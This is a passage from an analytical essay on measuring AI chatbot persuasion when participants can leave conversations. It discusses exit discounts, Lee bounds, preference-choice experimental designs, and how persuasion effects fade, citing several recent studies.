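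If the offer has no effect on people who don't engage, the second part is zero, and the effect on engagers is the intention-to-treat effect divided by the share who engage. In the example, that is 5 divided by 0.7, or about 7.1.

Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share of participants who engage estimates the effect on those who engage, assuming the chatbot doesn't change the beliefs of those who leave. That assumption can easily fail, because someone who leaves after the first reply has already read an argument. Suppose the intention-to-treat effect is 6 points and 60% of participants engage, which gives an estimate of 10 points. If the other 40% moved 3 points in the same direction because of what they read before leaving, the effect on those who engaged is only 8 points. If what they read irritated them and they moved 3 points the other way, the effect is 12 points.

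Researchers can make the condition more believable by counting everyone who saw the AI's first argument as engaged. But the result is then an average over people who read one paragraph and people who argued for twenty minutes.

### The election-rumour chatbot

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which many people barely used the chatbot. In the last two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers tried to protect 5,432 registered voters against false rumours by "prebunking", or refuting a claim before people encounter it in full.

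About nine in ten participants got a chatbot running GPT-4o, and the rest got articles containing the same information. The prebunking group's material rebutted rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. The control group's material covered making a plan to vote and the voting rights of people with felony convictions. Everyone then read two real articles that made the rumoured claims and rated their agreement with the rumour from 0 to 10.

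The survey sent most of the chatbot participants to a separate chat page, then brought them back for the final questions. They could therefore neglect the chat and still give a final answer. About 31% sent fewer than three messages.

Prebunking lowered agreement with the rumour by 0.32 points among everyone who answered. When the researchers excluded people who had sent fewer than three messages or had spent under five seconds on an article page, the reduction grew to 0.46. They attribute the difference to removing people who had seen little or none of the material, and they treat 0.32 as the main result.

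Their explanation is plausible, but the restricted comparison is not itself an experiment. People decided whether to send a third message after being assigned to a group, and the group seems to have influenced that decision. In the control chat, 71% sent at least three messages, compared with 67% in the prebunking chat, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0009). Among Republicans, who believed the rumours most at the start, the figures were 71% and 64%. Excluding less engaged participants therefore removes a larger share of Republicans from the prebunking group than from the control group.

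The analysis adjusts for party, and the reduction also grew among Republicans alone, from 0.31 to 0.46. But it cannot adjust for unrecorded differences, such as how much each person dislikes being corrected.

About 70% of the prebunking group engaged, counting both formats. As a rough check, dividing 0.32 by 0.7 gives 0.46, which matches the restricted estimate and suggests that selection did little to bias it. The check may also be slightly off, though, because someone who sent only two messages might already have read part of the first rebuttal.

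Exit may also help explain why the article seemed to work better than the chatbot, the opposite of what Linegar and colleagues had predicted. In a simple analysis that includes less engaged participants, the article lowered agreement by about 0.66 points and the chatbot by about 0.29. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, and the estimate is imprecise because only about one participant in nine got the article. But an article presents all its evidence at once, while a chatbot has to keep the person replying. A comparison limited to engaged people would hide this disadvantage of the chatbot.

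### When some final answers are missing

Some participants won't give a final answer even when a study asks everyone for one. About a third of the 8,093 people whom Linegar and colleagues assigned to a group are missing from the final sample. Most of them quit the survey, and the polling company YouGov removed the others for rushed or poor-quality answers. Even the intention-to-treat estimate of 0.32 is therefore based only on people who finished.

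In 2009 the economist David Lee published a way to work out how much damage missing answers could do. Suppose that 90% of the control group and 80% of the challenged group answer the final survey. For every 100 people in each group, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Ninety controls answered. Eighty of them would have answered even after a challenge, and a challenge would have driven away the other ten.
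2. Those ten make up 11.1% of the control answers (10 divided by 90), but nobody can tell which ten they are.
3. They might be the ten strongest believers. Trim the top 11.1% of control answers and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 challenged people who answered. This gives the smallest effect consistent with the data.
4. They might instead be the ten weakest believers. Put the top answers back, trim the bottom 11.1% and compare again. This gives the largest effect.

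If the controls average 74 and the challenged people average 66, the untrimmed effect is 8 points. If the ten highest control answers average 98, removing them leaves 80 answers that average 71, and the effect falls to 5. If the ten lowest average 34, removing those instead leaves 80 that average 79, and the effect rises to 13. Apart from sampling error, the true effect lies between 5 and 13.

These limits, called Lee bounds, apply only to people who would answer whichever group they were assigned to, so they do not cover people who left because of the challenge. In the example with the stubborn believers, the bounds would run from 7.1 to 15.7 points, and the average effect on everyone, 5 points, would fall outside them.

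In the election study, 67.9% of the control group and 66.3% of the prebunking group completed the survey, so the researchers had to trim only about 2% of the control answers. The reduction was 0.31 points before trimming, and trimming gave bounds of 0.14 and 0.48. Both bounds favor prebunking, but a gap of less than two percentage points in completion was enough to produce a range about as wide as the effect. The gap in engagement would require trimming about 6% of the engaged control participants, so the range around the restricted estimate would be even wider.

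Hackenburg and colleagues also used Lee bounds to show that the AI's lead over human persuaders was not just a result of its lower attrition.

The method assumes that if the challenge makes anyone quit, it doesn't also keep anyone who would have quit the control chat. That could easily be false, since some people may stay for a lively argument but quit a dull conversation. Suppose the challenge drives away five strong believers and the control chat bores five doubters into quitting. The response rates are equal, so the method trims nothing and produces a single wrong estimate instead of a range.

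Nobody can check the assumption directly, because each person is in only one group. Researchers can look for signs that it fails by comparing dropout between the groups separately for different kinds of people, such as those who began with strong beliefs and those who began with weak ones. If the challenge raises dropout among strong believers and lowers it among weak ones, the assumption is wrong, and they should trim each kind of person separately. The engagement figures in the election study show no such split by party. Engagement was lower in the prebunking chat among Democrats, Republicans and independents, although the difference among independents was only about one point.

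An overall test of dropout is less informative. Kim and colleagues' groups returned for the follow-up at similar rates, and the researchers found no sign that dropout varied by party, race, sex or education level. This is reassuring, but those characteristics don't show whether the people who most hated being contradicted were missing from the follow-up.

### Letting some participants choose

Lee bounds and full follow-up deal with people who enter a study and then leave. They don't show whether people who would never have started the conversation are easier or harder to persuade. To find out, researchers have to let some participants choose whether to have the conversation and assign others regardless of preference.

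The political scientists Brian Gaines and James Kuklinski proposed a simple experimental design in 2011. Applied to a chatbot, it randomly assigns people to three groups, where one gets the challenge, one gets a control chat and one chooses between the two. Suppose that belief afterwards averages 70 in the challenged group, 80 in the control group and 77 in the choice group, and that half the people in the choice group chose the challenge.

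The choice group differs from the control group only because the choosers received the challenge. Its average is 3 points lower, and choosers make up half the group, so the challenge moved them by an average of 6 points. The choice group differs from the challenged group only because the avoiders missed the challenge. That gap is 7 points, and avoiders make up the other half, so the challenge would have moved them by an average of 14 points. An ordinary experiment would have measured only the overall average effect, 10 points, and would not have revealed that the avoiders were more persuadable than the choosers.

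This calculation works only if the conversation has the same effect on a person whether they chose it or not. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues call this the assumption of no design effect in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (2019). It would fail if people resented being made to argue with a chatbot and held to their beliefs more firmly as a result.

The design also needs a reasonable share of people to choose the challenge, because the estimate for choosers is divided by that share. Random error doubles if half choose it, and would be multiplied by 250 at the 0.4% start rate from the unpaid Meta advertisements.

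The simple calculation doesn't work with three options, because knowing that someone would avoid one no longer reveals which of the others they would pick. Studies of partisan news need at least three: a conservative source, a liberal source and something non-political. *Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kevin Arceneaux, Martin Johnson and their colleagues approached the problem with separate experiments. In one, half the participants saw a randomly assigned programme and half chose their own. In another, participants stated a preference, and then everyone saw an assigned programme. The first experiment didn't record what the assigned viewers would have preferred, and the second didn't show whether people would act on their stated preference.

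Knox and colleagues combined the two. Everyone first states which option they would prefer. After some unrelated questions, which make people less likely to repeat their first answer automatically, the researchers randomly decide who gets an assigned option and who chooses freely. The aim is to estimate a separate effect for each kind of chooser:

τ(*a*, *a*′ | *c*) = E[*Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*′) | *C* = *c*]

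Here *Y*(*a*) and *Y*(*a*′) are the attitudes a person would have after options *a* and *a*′ respectively, and *C* is the option they would choose if free to do so. The formula gives the average difference between the two attitudes among people who would choose *c*. Averaging these effects, weighted by how many people would make each choice, gives the effect that an ordinary experiment measures.

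The free-choice group shows how often people choose something other than what they said they would. Knox and colleagues use that information to calculate upper and lower limits for each effect, as Lee did for missing answers.

De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues used this design with 7,298 Americans. Articles adapted from Fox News argued against legalising marijuana, articles adapted from MSNBC argued for it, and articles from the Food Network were about grocery shopping. In the free-choice group, 41% picked Fox, 30% the Food Network and 28% MSNBC. On an index from 0 (most favourable to legalisation) to 100 (most opposed), people who preferred and read Fox scored 16 points higher than people who preferred and read MSNBC.

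The effect of the articles themselves can be estimated from the assigned group. Among people who said they would rather read the Food Network, reading Fox instead of MSNBC shifted opinion 4 points in the conservative direction. The shift was 3.5 points among those who preferred Fox. Among those who preferred MSNBC, it was smaller and could be due to chance.

People who would normally avoid partisan news were therefore about as easy to persuade as its conservative audience. They usually go unpersuaded because they don't read it. But these figures compare two opposing articles, so they don't show how far either one moved people by itself, and they depend on people having stated their preferences accurately. The researchers also chose marijuana partly because the parties were not far apart on it, although they report similar patterns on three other issues.

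The result doesn't necessarily apply to AI. In the emotional support experiment described earlier, the AI had an advantage only among people who had chosen to talk to it, so the people who avoided it had less to gain.

The number of alternatives also matters. When de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues tried offering more entertainment options, so many people picked entertainment that the full study would have needed a larger sample than they could afford. Someone holding a phone has far more alternatives to arguing with a chatbot than any experiment offers, so studies will probably overestimate the share of people who would choose the chatbot.

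### Why conversation length has to be random

Comparing attitude change between short and long conversations doesn't reliably show whether more turns persuade more people, because participants choose when to stop. Someone who finds the argument interesting may stay longer and also be more open to it, which makes long conversations look more persuasive even if the later turns add nothing. But someone convinced by the first reply may leave at once, which makes short conversations look more persuasive. The same data can include both kinds of people, and a chart of attitude change by number of turns won't separate them.

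The number of turns is also a poor measure of how much persuasion someone received. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where participants also chose when to stop, conversations with the slowed AI lasted about as many turns as those with the fast one but changed opinion by 4.2 points less. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the fast one.

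To measure the effect of extra turns, researchers have to randomize the maximum length of the conversation. One group's chats might end after three turns and another's after eight, with people in both groups free to leave sooner. Neither the participant nor the AI would know the limit. If the AI knew, it might present its best evidence sooner in the shorter chats, and the first three turns would no longer be comparable between groups.

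A three-turn limit might produce an effect of 9 points and an eight-turn limit 10. If 40% of the eight-turn group continued past the third turn, the extra turns moved those people by an average of 2.5 points (1 divided by 0.4). Dividing by the share who continued is safer here than it was for engagement, because people who leave by the third turn have the same experience under either limit. An abrupt ending could still annoy people, so the AI needs a polite way to close the conversation.

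*Just the Facts* came close to this kind of design, with two lengths. It compared a single message with a full conversation and found no substantial difference.

### A protocol for an AI study

The following design combines free exit, full follow-up and random length:

1. Recruit people for two short questionnaires, a day apart. Pay for the first immediately and promise a larger payment for the second, which they receive whether or not they use the chatbot.
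2. In the first questionnaire, ask people to describe a belief that matters to them and rate how sure they are of it. Ask whether they would accept an invitation to discuss it with an AI that disagrees, then ask some unrelated questions.
3. Randomly assign everyone to a chat that challenges the belief or to a control chat on an unrelated subject. In both, set the limit at random to one, three or eight turns, and keep it hidden from the person and the AI.
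4. Open both kinds of chat with the same short greeting, which contains no argument. People who leave without writing anything will then have seen nothing that could persuade them.
5. Show a "leave" button from the start, with a note that leaving doesn't affect payment. There is no minimum number of turns.
6. Send everyone the second questionnaire the next day, including people who never wrote a message or who closed the browser. A fixed delay means that those who left early and those who stayed answer after the same interval. Send reminders, and ask again a month later.
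7. Record the turn at which each person leaves, and how many words and claims the AI had shown them by then.
8. Before collecting any data, commit to the analysis. The main result is the intention-to-treat effect for each length limit. For the effect on engagers, count everyone who received the AI's first argument. Calculate Lee bounds if the groups answer the second questionnaire at different rates, and compare dropout among people with strong and weak initial beliefs.

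The answers in step 2 would show whether people who say they would decline the invitation are harder to persuade. Adding a group whose AI agrees with them, and comparing exit rates, would show how many exits are a reaction to disagreement.

Such a study would need about 700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect, assuming final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for starting beliefs. Detecting a 1-point difference between the three-turn and eight-turn limits would require about 6,300 per group, so a study with an ordinary budget could measure the effect of offering the conversation much more precisely than the effect of its later turns.

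## How to discount a per-conversation effect for exit

Most published effects come from people who were paid to have a conversation. For now, anyone estimating the effect on a population therefore has to combine separate measurements of how many people start a conversation, when they leave, and how much their beliefs have changed by then.

### The formula

1. Start with everyone who received the offer and find the start rate, *r*. Assume for now that the offer has no effect on people who never start.
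2. Sort the people who start by how many turns they complete before leaving. Call the share who complete exactly *k* turns *p*ₖ.
3. Estimate how far the conversation has moved each of these groups by the time they leave. Call this τₖ.
4. Multiply each share by its effect, add the results, and multiply the total by the start rate.

For a conversation of up to *n* turns:

effect per person offered = *r* × (*p*₀τ₀ + *p*₁τ₁ + … + *p*ₙτₙ)

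The exit hazard supplies the shares. Let *h*ₖ be the hazard at turn *k*, where leaving during a turn means leaving before reading the AI's reply. To complete exactly *k* turns, a person has to stay through all of them and leave during the next:

*p*ₖ = (1 − *h*₁) × … × (1 − *h*ₖ) × *h*ₖ₊₁

The people who complete all *n* turns have no next turn, so the last term drops out for them.

In this example, a six-turn conversation has an exit hazard of 10% at every turn, so 0.9⁶, or 53%, of people finish it. Those who finish move by 12 points. The table shows three assumptions about the people who leave early.

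| Turns completed | Share of starters | Effect if only finishers change | Effect if each turn adds 2 points | Effect if the first reply does two thirds of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0 | 4 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 7.3% | 0 | 6 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 6.6% | 0 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 0 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 53.1% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Average per starter | | 6.4 | 8.4 | 9.9 |

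The exit discount is the average effect divided by the full effect. Here it is 0.53, 0.70 or 0.82, depending on the column, even though the same people leave at the same moments in all three. These figures don't account for people who never started the conversation.

The discount depends on when people leave as well as how many finish. If 53% of people finish a six-turn conversation and each completed turn adds 2 points, the average effect is 6.4 points when everyone else leaves during the first turn and 11.1 points when they leave during the sixth.

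### How much of the effect comes early

The third column is probably closest to the truth for a chatbot that puts its evidence in its first reply. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the message alone achieved 71% and 66% of the conversation's effect. In the group's 2026 experiments, the AI's replies averaged more than 200 words, so someone who left after reading one had typically seen more text than the message contained.

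The debaters' results in the 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. After coaching, they made about 4.6 checkable claims in a whole conversation, fewer than the AI made in an average reply, but still achieved about 70% of the AI's effect. The first few claims seem to have much more effect than those made much later.

Studies that ask people for their views during the conversation also find that movement slows. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants rated their acceptance of the persuasion over five turns. In the control condition, acceptance rose after the first turn, but the ratings at turns three, four and five didn't differ significantly from one to the next. Jiang and colleagues found that people became less likely to change their position as a debate went on, and that from the 21st turn they mostly kept the position they had. People still debating at turn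 21 are unusual, though, so the late turns might have moved those who had already stopped.

Fixing the length avoids that problem. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* used 255 four-turn dialogues and asked participants for their belief throughout. Beliefs changed differently from one participant to another. This matters for the formula because τₖ is the effect on the people who leave after *k* turns, and their beliefs may have changed less by then than the average participant's.

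A different column applies to a chatbot that starts slowly. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' first experiment had instructions to keep each reply under 60 words and to ask what the person thought, so someone who left after one reply had missed most of its case.

### Avoiding a double discount

The per-conversation effects from paid studies already include some exit. In the second of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with the AI averaged 6.5 of a possible ten turns. Across the first two experiments, the AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points. Because that average includes conversations that people ended early, treating it as the effect of ten full turns and then discounting for exit would count the same departures twice.

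The discount should reflect the difference between exit in the paid study and exit outside it. If people outside the study would stay for an average of three turns, and each turn contributes equally, the effect falls from 13.9 to 6.4 points. If two thirds of the effect instead comes with the first reply, the effect falls only to about 11 points.

### When the people who stay are different

It is tempting to skip the sum and multiply the average effect by the average completion rate. This works only if completion and persuadability are unrelated. Let *S* be the share of the conversation that a person completes, and let τ be the effect the whole conversation would have on them. If the effect builds up evenly, that person moves by *S* × τ, and the average over everyone is:

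E[*S*τ] = E[*S*] E[τ] + Cov(*S*, τ)

E means the average. The covariance, Cov(*S*, τ), is positive if people who complete more of the conversation are easier to persuade, and negative if they are harder.

Suppose a conversation would move one group by 12 points and another group of equal size by 4, an average of 8. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second complete it, the average completion rate is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives 4.0 points, but the true figure is half of 0.8 × 12 plus half of 0.2 × 4, which is 5.2. If the completion rates are swapped, so that the more persuadable group is the one that tends to leave, the true figure is 2.8. Multiplying the averages therefore gives a result 1.2 points too low in the first case and 1.2 points too high in the second.

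There is evidence for both a positive and a negative correlation between willingness to talk and openness to persuasion. Chen and colleagues found their paid participants more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came from advertisements, which suggests a positive correlation. The experiment on emotional support described earlier also fits a positive correlation.

But people who start out opposed to a position have the most room to move. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial support and 3.7 points among those with fairly high initial support. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that opponents also got angrier and argued more in their heads, so they may be the first to leave when they aren't paid to stay,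 which would make the covariance negative.

People who stay in a conversation can also resist persuasion. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, participants who were warned of the chatbot's intent wrote slightly more messages than those who weren't, but were persuaded half as much. The warning caused both differences, so the result doesn't show how people differ naturally, but it does rule out treating a long conversation as a sign that someone is receptive.

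Other results suggest a covariance near zero. People who preferred to avoid partisan news were about as persuadable as the Fox audience, and in the election-rumour study the effect among engaged participants was close to what the simple calculation predicts. None of these studies measured free exit and persuadability in the same people, so the evidence doesn't support assuming either a positive or a negative covariance by default. A sensible estimate would use the product and show how the result changes if the covariance is positive or negative. In the example above, the range would be 30% either way.

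The range could be much wider for the decision to start a conversation. When fewer than one person in a hundred accepts an invitation, those who do can be very different from everyone else, and only their response to the argument counts.

### A recruited audience

About 0.9% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement offering a $1 gift card had a conversation of at least two messages. Multiplying that share by the 13.9-point effect gives about 0.12 points per person who saw the advertisement.

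This figure is an illustration. It combines American social media users with British survey participants, different policies and different models, and it assumes that the full effect carries over to people who might stop after two messages. Changing the assumptions gives a sense of how much they matter:

| Assumption | Average effect per person shown the advertisement |
|---|---|
| No payment, one message or more, full effect | 0.05 points |
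| $1 offer, two messages or more, full effect | 0.12 points |
| The same, plus two thirds of the effect on people who wrote one message | 0.16 points |
| $1 offer, two messages or more, half the effect | 0.06 points |

None of these choices brings the average close to a whole point. Doubling the start rate would double the average, as would doubling the effect to 28 points, but a doubled start rate is much easier to imagine. The start rates described earlier range from 0.4% for the unpaid advertisement to 81% for the vaccine chatbot that schools offered to parents, a factor of about 200, while the AI's effects on policy opinions mostly fall between 6 and 20 points.

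The average is 0.12 points because about one person in 113 has the conversation and moves by 14 points, while the other 112 don't move at all. A campaign that could aim its advertisement at undecided voters in a close district would care about that one person more than the average suggests.

### An assistant people already use

With a general-purpose assistant, the formula doesn't include the start rate, and only later exit reduces the effect. If the assistant made the same six-turn case as in the first example, the average effect would be 6.4 to 9.9 points per person challenged, at least fifty times the figure for the advertisement.

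An assistant helping with a speech may spend only one sentence on the mistaken claim. Nobody has measured how much such a sentence changes a belief, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose it moves people by 2 points, and four in five then carry on with their task. The fifth argues, and the assistant's further replies bring that person's total to 8 points. One in five is roughly how often people pushed back after explicit challenges in Huang's study of chat logs. The average effect is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8, or 3.2 points. In this example, arguing increases the person's exposure to the evidence, but it would reduce that exposure if the assistant gave way.

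Comparing this effect with the advertisement's requires averaging the 3.2 points over everyone who uses the assistant. If one user in a hundred gets such a correction in a month, the average is 0.03 points per user, a quarter of the advertisement's effect. The assistant's average effect exceeds the advertisement's when about 4% of users get one each month.

The two averages also differ in direction, because a campaign's chatbot pushes everyone towards one policy, while an assistant may correct mistakes on both sides. It might correct one person's claim that a tax cut pays for itself and another's claim that a tax rise costs nothing. Both people could end up better informed while average opinion on taxes stays the same. An assistant's corrections can shift a population's opinion only if they favour one side, either because more of the mistakes favour the other side or because the assistant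 favours that side.

### What happens to people who leave

The simplest use of the formula assumes that everyone who leaves keeps their belief unchanged. Someone who leaves after a good first reply probably believes the claim somewhat less, and the second and third columns of the first table allow for that. Someone who leaves angry may believe it more strongly than before. Wardle and colleagues list reinforcing resistant participants' beliefs as a potential harm that research on AI debunking should assess.

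When most people finish a conversation, those who leave early would have to harden severely in their belief to cancel its average benefit. In the six-turn example, 47% leave early. If each of them hardened by 3 points and each finisher softened by 12, the average benefit would still be 5.0 points. The leavers would have to harden by 13.6 points each to bring the average to zero.

When hardly anyone starts the conversation, however, the advertisement would cancel the whole 0.12-point gain if it irritated everyone who saw it enough to move them an eighth of a point in the wrong direction. An experiment would need far more than the usual few thousand participants to detect a change that small.

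Campaigns could also face a backlash. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, participants who learned of the chatbot's intent found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign than participants who saw only the AI label. The average change in support for the policy doesn't include this reaction.

People can also take the question to another AI that reassures them. Suppose a challenge moves people by an average of 8.4 points, and a quarter of them then find an assistant that persuades them to return fully to their original view. The lasting average effect is then 6.3 points. Neither the original conversation's log nor a questionnaire given straight afterwards would show the loss. Existing studies of switching give no figure for the share of people who do this, so the quarter is only an illustration.

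### When agreement holds people longer than challenge

If people stay longer with an AI that agrees with them, exit reduces its effect less than it reduces the effect of an AI that challenges them. In a paid study, one chatbot might strengthen a belief by 2 points per turn and another might weaken it by 2. If users outside the study have a 5% chance of leaving the agreeable chatbot before each turn, including the first, and a 15% chance of leaving the challenging one, then over six turns the first strengthens the belief by an average of 10.1 points and the second weakens it by 7.1.

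If half of a population started talking to the agreeable chatbot and half to the challenging one, people would end up on average 1.5 points more attached to their existing beliefs, even though the paid study found the two effects equal. The imbalance would grow if people returned more often to the agreeable chatbot, as their stated intentions suggest they might, or if assistants agreed with people more often than they challenged them.

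The two hazards are invented, and the evidence for a gap between them is thin. People in Huang's logs left only slightly more often after a challenge, and Kim and colleagues' participants wrote longer messages to a chatbot that disagreed. The calculation is still worth doing because the usual estimate applies a single discount to all conversations, which amounts to assuming that the gap is zero.

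### Fading is a separate discount

People who leave a conversation early receive less of the persuasion, and the effect of what they do receive can fade afterward. It is better to discount for exit and fading separately, because a charity asking for a donation at the end of the chat needs to account only for exit, while a health agency hoping to change a belief permanently also needs to account for fading.

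The longest follow-up so far comes from Hackenburg and colleagues. In September 2026 they invited everyone from their experiments to take another survey, and 2,782 participants from the three attitude experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, they could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on a new decision about four and a half months later.

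The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, and nearly a third of the participants in the attitude experiments didn't take part. People who had talked to the AI returned at a similar rate to those who had talked to humans, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers adjusted for missing answers. Applying the same loss to the advertisement example leaves an effect of just under 0.02 points per person shown the advertisement.

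More of the effect survives over shorter periods. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In Chen and colleagues' study, 57% of the effect on an index of three immigration questions remained after five weeks. Persistence also depends on the subject. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that most of the effect of a five-minute chat on Democrats' warmth towards Republicans had gone within a week, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in people's moral judgments persisted for 14 days.

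These figures don't fit a constant rate of decay. If 40% of an effect survived each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the long follow-up found around 14%. The studies used different models and policies, but the most likely pattern is a steep early drop followed by a slow one. Extending a one-month figure at the same rate would therefore underestimate how long AI persuasion lasts.

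Repeated conversations could offset some of the fading. If a monthly conversation added 8.4 points and 40% of the total effect survived until the next one, the total after each conversation would climb towards 14 points (8.4 divided by 0.6). Someone who never returned after the first conversation would be down to 3.4 points after a month. This holds only if the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful if the AI has already used its best evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues call the effect of repeated conversations an open question.

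### How heavy should the discount be?

One argument for a heavy discount is that few people may choose to have the conversation at all. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that most people are busy and not very interested in politics, so the number willing to spend five to ten minutes discussing it with a persuasive AI may be a fraction of those willing to watch a 15- or 30-second advertisement. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an earlier essay, argues more generally that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

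Hackenburg and colleagues, whose group includes Tappin, also describe their own 14-minute conversations as demanding to reproduce outside a paid survey.

Tappin adds that the effect of a chatbot depends on what it replaces. A campaign without a chatbot might have sent the same people a written message. In the 2025 experiments, the conversation with GPT-4o had an effect 2.9 points larger than the written message, so switching to the chatbot would gain the campaign 2.9 points per person rather than the full effect of about 10. Exit could erase that gain. If everyone read the message but the chatbot persuaded only people who finished the conversation, more than 71% would have to finish for the chatbot to have the larger average effect.

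A change in attitude may also not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting them to sign a petition. Any fixed rate for converting 0.12 attitude points into votes would therefore be a guess, and could be too high or too low.

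The case against a heavy discount is that it generalises from chatbots offered by strangers to all AI. People who consult an assistant about politics have already chosen to engage. Much of the effect seems to come with the first reply, before most people have had a chance to leave, and paid studies already include some people who left early. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* argues that even subtle effects could add up to large changes because so many people rely on chatbots. The 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues also show that models are improving.

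A more persuasive model would add little to the average effect of a chatbot that recruits users through advertising. Even if the chatbot had moved everyone who wrote at least one message by 20 points, the advertisement with the $1 offer would have moved its audience by an average of only 0.25 points. A discount of around 99% for this kind of campaign is hard to dispute unless someone finds a much better way to get people to start a conversation.

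Applying the same 99% discount to an assistant would be a mistake, because nearly all of it comes from people who never open the chat. The exit discount could be quite mild for someone an assistant has just contradicted. But there is no measured effect to discount in that case, because the experiments tested a determined persuader making dozens of claims, and an everyday assistant usually offers a sentence or two before returning to the task.
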